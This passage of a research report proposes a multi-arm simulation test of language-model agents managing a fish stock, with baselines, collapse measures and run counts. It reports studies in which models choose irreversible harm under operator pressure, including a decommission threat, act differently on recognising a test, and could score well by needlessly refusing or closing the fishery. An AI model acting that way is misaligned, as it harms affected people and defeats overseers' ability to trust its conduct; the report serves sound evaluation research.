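An early warning in a fishery that is known to have declined is weak evidence that a rule works, because a rule that gave a warning every year would also have given one. Researchers also need to run the rule on healthy fisheries, preferably ones they did not use to design it, and count the false alarms.

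A retrospective test also can't show what would have happened after a rule set a different catch from the historical one, as the trained policy did for Argentine hake. The records only describe the stock under the historical catch, so estimating the stock under the rule again requires an operating model.

The test must also use the data that managers had at the time. For northern cod, a rule tested on the much lower figures in the 2026 assessment would seem to detect a shortage in 2022, but the official estimates still did not show one three years later.

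## Designing evaluations for resource-managing agents

None of the simulations of language-model agents described so far combines a sole manager, a slow-growing stock and unreliable data. GovSim's agents share a lake whose fish can double in a month, and BioBlue's lone harvester always knows how much is left. The test proposed below would combine all three. Nobody has run it, and its figures come from calculations on the model stock. Existing studies give reasons for many of its parts.

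### A sole manager and six arms

In the proposed test, an agent manages the model stock alone for 50 simulated years. Each year it receives some data and sets a catch, and the remaining stock then grows along the logistic curve. Random variation makes the next year's stock up to 10% larger or smaller than the curve predicts. The stock starts unfished at 1,000, and a die-off in year 25 kills half of it without warning. A run should include both a full stock and a depleted one, because experiments by Moxnes and by Hey's team suggest that people make different mistakes in each case.

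The agent has to maximise its total catch plus the fish left at the end, so it has no reason to empty the stock in year 50. A tonne counts the same in every year. With average growth, the best plan is to take 500 tonnes in the first year and 100 in each later year, close the fishery for three seasons after the die-off, and then resume. The total is 5,678 tonnes, made up of 5,078 caught and 600 left at the end.

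Each arm (version) of the experiment changes one thing. In the arms that use catch per unit effort (CPUE), b is the exponent that links CPUE to the stock, and a value below 1 means hyperstability.

| Arm | What the agent faces | Best stock to leave |
|---|---|---|
| True stock | Exact stock size and growth curve | 500 |
| Honest catch rates | CPUE with b = 1, and surveys for sale | 500 |
| Misleading catch rates | The same prompt, but b = 0.3 | 500 |
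| Delayed capacity | True stock, but new boats arrive two years after the order | Depends on the cost of boats |
| Falling productivity | True stock, but the growth rate drops from 0.4 to 0.2 in year 10 | 500 |
| Stated discount rate | True stock, and a prompt that sets the rate at 5% or 20% | 437.5 or 250 |

In the two CPUE arms, catch rates have a typical random error of 5%. A survey reveals the true stock, but the agent forfeits 5 units of catch, a twentieth of an ordinary year's, to run it. Suppose the agent wrongly assumes that catch rates are proportional to the stock and tries to leave 500 after each harvest. It succeeds in the first year. In the second, the true stock is 600, but the catch rate is still at 86% of its starting level, so the agent believes the stock is 858 and takes 358. The next catch rate implies a stock of 707, which is better than the 600 the agent expected. By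 the fourth year only 84 remain after the harvest, and the fishery then yields about 33 a year instead of 100. The agent loses more than half of the possible value over the run.

One survey in the second year would expose the problem by showing a stock of 600 where the catch rate implied 858. The agent could then calculate b from those numbers. Later surveys would still be useful at b = 0.3, where a 5% error in the catch rate becomes an 18% error in the stock estimate. At b = 1, a yearly survey would cost 5 and save less than 1. An agent can't know at first which arm it is in, so one or two early surveys are sensible in both.

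The agent in the delayed-capacity arm starts with 60 boats, each of which can catch 0.1% of the stock a year. About 167 boats are enough to take 100 from a stock of 600, but a larger fleet looks profitable at first because the stock is full. When catches first fall, researchers would count the boats the agent owns or has on order. They can state the delivery time in the prompt without giving away the answer. Joo and colleagues recount an experiment by Croson and Donohue in which people failed to count goods on order even though they knew how demand varied.

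When the growth rate halves, an agent that keeps leaving 500 automatically reduces its catch to about 50. An agent that has settled on taking 100 a year reduces the stock below 100 by year 17. The first sign is that the stock regrows to 550 instead of 600, which is easy to miss because it is within the normal range of variation.

### What each failure would mean

An agent that overfishes when it can see the exact stock and its growth curve either discounts more heavily than instructed or can't use the information. Varying the stated discount rate helps to separate these explanations. If the agent leaves fewer fish as the rate rises, but always too few, it may be discounting more heavily than instructed. If it leaves the same amount at every rate, it probably isn't calculating the trade-off between present and future catches.

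If the agent does well with reliable catch rates but badly with misleading ones, it trusts the signal too much. Failure in both CPUE arms would suggest more basic trouble with converting catch rates into a stock estimate or allowing for random error. If the agent fails only when boats arrive late, it is probably overlooking its earlier orders, and if it fails only when growth slows, it is probably repeating a catch that used to be safe. These comparisons require an agent that can manage a visible stock, because one that can't will do badly in almost every test, and its other failures will reveal little.

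Researchers should score what the agent does, even when its written reasoning is good. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) tested 16 frontier models on purchasing decisions whose effects arrived later. Models often wrote the right diagnosis but didn't act on it. After serious shortages, GPT-6 Astra raised its orders in only 3 of the 26 cases where it had noted the need to restock, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 5 of 24.

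Researchers should test several agents on a shared stock last, and only use agents that have managed it well alone, so that they can tell the effects of competition from those of poor management. Groups also produce noisier results. *MANGO Arena* reran its supply-chain games with the same demand and found that the variability of orders at one company differed by a factor of up to 17 between runs, because small differences in early decisions grew along the chain.

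### Baselines and measures

Four baselines would put an agent's score in context. The full-information optimum is the best possible result, and constant escapement, applied to the same data the agent receives, shows what a simple rule could achieve. Any competent agent should beat a fixed quota, and comparing the agent with human players would show whether it improves on the people it might replace.

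Simple rules can be hard to beat. In *Measuring and Teaching*, only GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 beat a fixed buying rule on average. Rawat pairs the calculated optimum with an agent that maximises each year's profit and ignores the stock. In a fishery with the same growth rate as the model stock, this short-sighted agent takes 50% more than the maximum sustainable yield and empties the stock in about 15 years. A similar agent would be a useful check on the proposed test, because a stock that survives it is too hard to deplete.

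To compare agents with human players, evaluators need to give both the same instructions and data. *MANGO Arena* describes a planned comparison in which student teams play by the same rules as the models.

The table applies six measures to the true-stock arm with average growth. The fixed quota is 90 a year.

| Measure | Definition | Best plan | Fixed quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value lost | Shortfall in catch plus remaining fish, compared with the optimum | 0% | 43% |
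| Collapse | Whether the stock left after a harvest ever falls below 100 | No | Yes |
| Speed of response | Years after the die-off until the catch is small enough for the stock to grow | 0 | Never |
| Recovery | Years after the die-off until at least 450 remain after a harvest | 2 | Never |
| Surveys bought | Number bought, where the agent has to estimate the stock | Not applicable | Not applicable |
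| Needless closures | Seasons without fishing although the stock is above the best level | 0 | 0 |

Boats still fill the quota of 90 in year 36, eleven years after the die-off, but find almost nothing the next year. Without the die-off, the same quota would have lost only an eighth of the possible value and never caused a collapse. An agent can lose the same value by taking too much or too little, so researchers also need to count collapses and needless closures.

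Evaluations also need a precise definition of the chance of collapse. *Workshop on Guidelines for Management Strategy Evaluations (WKGMSE2)* (Bertignac, Bjornsson and colleagues, 2019) sets out three definitions used by the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which advises governments on fisheries in the North Atlantic. In one simulated 20-year example, the average yearly chance of the stock falling below the limit was 3%, the chance in the worst year was 22%, and the chance of falling below it at least once was 42%. ICES normally requires the chance in the worst year to be no more than 5%. For an agent that can ruin a stock only once, the chance of at least one collapse during the run is the easiest to interpret.

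### How many runs are enough

Suppose an agent completes 60 runs of one arm without a collapse. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, give a rule for such cases, which they wrote for surgeons who report no complications. If an event hasn't happened in n trials, and n is above 30, the upper 95% confidence limit for its true rate is

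maximum rate = 3/n

If an agent completes 60 runs without a collapse, the 95% upper confidence limit on its collapse rate is about 5%. An agent with a true collapse rate of 5% has a probability of 0.95^60, or 4.6%, of completing all 60 runs without a collapse. The clean record therefore makes a rate much above 5% unlikely, but it isn't enough to distinguish an agent that never fails from one that loses one fishery in 25.

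The agent would need 300 runs without a collapse to support a 1% limit on the risk of collapse. A single collapse raises the number needed to support a 5% limit from about 60 to 93. Fisheries scientists have the same problem when they test harvest rules. Bertignac and colleagues calculate that if the true risk is 5%, an estimate from 100 simulations will usually fall between 1% and 9%, and one from 1,000 simulations between 4% and 6%.

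The test requires 21,000 decisions from each model, with 60 runs per arm and the discount arm run at both rates. *MANGO Arena* collected more than 800 decisions from three small models for less than $1, so a small model might complete the test for about $25. Frontier models would cost far more. Every agent and baseline should face the same 60 sequences of good and bad years, so that none benefits from better luck. Researchers should also repeat some sequences, because Long and colleagues found large differences between identical runs.

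Evaluations need to record failed requests to a model separately from the model's decisions. In the first round of *MANGO Arena*, 22 of one model's 288 calls failed, and the software recorded each failure as an order of zero. In a fishery evaluation, the same error would look like a decision to close the season, so an unreliable connection could make an agent that overfishes appear cautious.

### Pressure from the operator

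The six arms measure how well an agent manages the stock under neutral instructions. An operator may also demand a large catch, much as ministers and companies have put pressure on human managers. *Beyond the greenwash* (Northen and Wang, 2026) tested how language models respond to such demands. Each of its 40 scenarios offers a choice between an option that benefits everyone and one that does harm for short-term gain, and in 22 the harm is irreversible.

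The researchers presented each scenario at six levels of pressure and counted how often a model chose irreversible harm. The table shows the results for Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, before the researchers trained it further.

| Level | Pressure in the prompt | Chose irreversible harm |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | 0% |
| L1 | A performance target | 0% |
| L2 | One measure is all that counts | 9% |
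| L3 | A threat to decommission the model | 14% |
| L4 | An instruction to ignore side effects | 64% |
| L5 | Maximum pressure | 77% |

This model looks perfectly safe under neutral instructions. Extra training on documents about human and ecological welfare reduced the rate at which it chose harm at L5 to 5%, but the version with the most intensive training still chose harm 32% of the time.

Northen and Wang combine the six levels into a score from 0 to 1, where 0 means the model never chose irreversible harm. In September 2026 they scored 21 models. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 both scored 0.000, the next five scored between 0.114 and 0.232, and the worst scored 0.927. The test can no longer separate the best models, and a model that scores zero might still choose irreversible harm under a kind of pressure that the test lacks. The answer format also affects scores, as two models scored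 zero when they had to answer immediately but 0.173 and 0.136 when they could reason first.

A model could earn a perfect score by always refusing to act, so the study also included 16 scenarios where going ahead is right, such as controlling a crop pest. Qwen3-30B and its three further-trained versions went ahead in all 16. The proposed test counts needless closures so that always refusing can't earn a perfect score there either.

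The study has several limits, most of which Northen and Wang state themselves. They ran each model once, on 22 irreversible scenarios per level. Changing only the software library moved Qwen3-30B's score from 0.250 to 0.196. They keep the scenarios private so that models can't train on them, which also prevents others from checking the wording. Claude models helped write the scenarios, which could favour the Claude models at the top of the ranking. The models also made separate choices, so they didn't have to manage the consequences of earlier ones over 50 years.

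Researchers could add the six levels of pressure to the true-stock arm. Because a catch is a number, they could detect small effects that a choice between two options would miss. Suppose an agent leaves a stock of 500 under neutral instructions but 420 when the operator threatens to replace it. The smaller stock is in no danger and still yields 97 a year, but the pressure has clearly changed the agent's behaviour.

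Some kinds of pressure also change the goal. If the operator says that only this season's catch counts, an agent that empties the stock is following its instructions. Regulators or the agent's developers need to decide beforehand whether it should refuse. The test can record whether the agent warned anyone.

### Textbook fisheries

A model may recognise the fishery from its training data and recite the answer. When Yuan and colleagues ran GovSim, one agent named the logistic growth model and began to describe the maximum sustainable yield, although the prompt stated only that the fish double up to a limit. Logistic growth was the wrong model, and with the values the agent gave, r = 1 and K = 100, it would support a catch of only 5 tonnes per agent. The agent instead took 10 tonnes, which was right for that lake. It didn't rely on the model it recalled to set its catch, but a weaker agent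 might.

Changing the growth curve would show whether an agent relies on memory. If the stock followed the hockey-stick model from the earlier example, an agent that ignored its data and left the textbook 500 instead of 714 would lose 30% of the possible catch. Researchers could also describe the stock as an aquifer or an invented organism and check whether the agent's decisions change.

Keeping part of the test private would help it stay useful for longer. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, examined 26 AI benchmarks and found 57 ways a benchmark can mislead people who use it to make decisions. Most scored poorly on longevity, partly because their test questions were public. The two that scored best kept important material private. A fishery simulator can generate new fish stocks for every evaluation, so its designers can publish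 the code and withhold only the settings.

The same study found that 16 of the 26 benchmarks defined their task too broadly to cover it properly. A pass on the proposed test should therefore count as evidence about managing one stock of a certain kind, not about fisheries in general. McGregor and colleagues left out failure modes specific to simulators, such as poor calibration, so a good rating on their scale wouldn't mean that the simulated fish behave like real ones.

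### Agents that know they are being tested

An agent may also behave differently because it recognises a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether records of conversations and coding sessions came from a test or from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Each company's newest model did better than its older ones. The models might notice tests less when nobody asks them about it. Li and colleagues recommend reporting these detection scores next to the results of safety tests.

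An agent that recognises a test might fish more carefully because someone is watching, less carefully because the fish aren't real, or just as it normally would. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Nayan and colleagues that found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

The evidence on how much evaluation awareness affects models' behavior is mixed. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Schoen and colleagues found that adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, while Knecht and colleagues found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier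 model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

An agent can easily recognise a simulated fishery that uses round numbers and runs for exactly 50 years. In a more realistic shadow trial, the agent would receive real survey data as they arrive and recommend catches, while human managers continued to set the quota. Researchers could then check whether its advice resembles its decisions in the simulator. The trial would take years, though, and couldn't show how the stock would have responded to the catches the agent recommended.

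### Stocks that forgive mistakes

Many simulated stocks recover faster than real ones. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026), the resource multiplies by a random factor between 1 and 3 each cycle, so on average it doubles, as in GovSim. The fishery in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) grows more slowly, at a rate of 0.3, and closes for good if the stock falls below 100, a thirtieth of its carrying capacity. But the simulation runs for only 15 rounds, which may be too short for slow depletion to become visible.

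The model stock also recovers fairly quickly. It needs three closed seasons after the die-off, while a whale-like stock that grows by at most 5% a year would need 22, almost all of the remaining years. Researchers should therefore repeat the test with a slow-growing stock and with one that dies out if it falls below a threshold. An agent that passes only with the model stock has only been shown to manage a resource that recovers quickly from mistakes.

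### The objection from institutions

A critic could argue that institutions are the main cause of collapse, so testing an agent's reasoning misses the problem and a better manager would change little. Canada's fisheries minister set the 1989 cod quota far above the scientific advice, and fleets have often depleted stocks because nobody could exclude their competitors.

The northern cod record supports this only in part, since estimation errors account for most of the excess quota in the rough calculation earlier. Good advice can also limit the damage a bad institution does. In 1989 the minister set the quota about 77% above the recommended level. Suppose a minister exceeded the advice by that much every year, and the advice came from an agent that knew the true size of the model stock and recommended catches that would leave 500. The stock would still settle at about 457 after each harvest,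 because the recommended catch shrinks as the stock declines. But if the minister refused to let the catch fall, the quota would become fixed, and a bad enough year could destroy the stock however good the advice was.

Rehm's simulations of self-governing groups suggest that both matter. In the fishery that couldn't feed everyone, letting one agent enact laws without a vote raised the share of groups that survived without starvation from 2.5% to 15%. Longer reasoning and a treasury each produced larger gains, but there were too few runs to rank these changes reliably. Rehm also found that adding one sentence could make agents approve their own removal 91% of the time instead of 2.5%, so an agent's behaviour can depend heavily on how an institution words its questions.

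The objection is a good reason to test the agent as part of the full management procedure, including boats that exceed their quotas and officials who resist cuts, but a weaker reason to skip the sole-manager test. Passing the sole-manager test doesn't guarantee that a fishery is safe, but an agent that depletes a stock even without rivals or a minister to contend with shouldn't set catches in a real fishery.

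### Conditions on use

Fisheries bodies already use simulations to restrict the use of harvest rules. When ICES (2019) simulated its own standard rule for North Sea herring, the chance of the stock falling below its limit exceeded 5%, so the rule did not count as precautionary in its existing form. Long-term catches differed by less than 2% between the strategies ICES compared, so a more cautious strategy need not have reduced them much.

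For an AI agent, a failure in one arm could lead to a specific restriction instead of a ban.

| Test result | Possible condition |
|---|---|
| Depletes the stock when catch rates mislead | An independent survey every year, which the agent can't cancel |
| Orders too many boats | People decide how many boats to build |
| Reacts slowly when growth falls | Each quota expires after a year unless a new survey supports it |
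| Takes more under operator pressure | The operator can't change the agent's instructions without outside approval |
| Closes the fishery needlessly | People review every closure |

Even an agent that passes every arm of the evaluation should work within limits it can't change, because, as Bertignac and colleagues point out, simulations can't establish whether the absolute risk is above or below 5%. A separate program could cap the catch at a sixth of the latest independent survey estimate. If the agent took the maximum every year, the model stock would settle at 500 after each harvest. If the surveys were always 25% too high, it would settle at 342 and still yield 90 a year. The cap has to be safe even when the agent always reaches it, because a limit can become a target, as happened with the 20% tolerance for Atlantic bluefin tuna. The drawback is that the agent can't take the whole surplus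 when the stock is unusually large.

The program could also close the fishery whenever the survey estimate falls below 250, and reopen it only after two consecutive estimates above 400. Neither the agent nor its operator should be able to postpone the survey or edit the result. If an estimate falls outside the range that the simulations produced, people should take over until they know why, as tuna managers can under their provisions for exceptional circumstances. A new version of the model should not be allowed to set catches until it has passed the test again, since even changing the software library altered the score by about a fifth in Northen and Wang's study.
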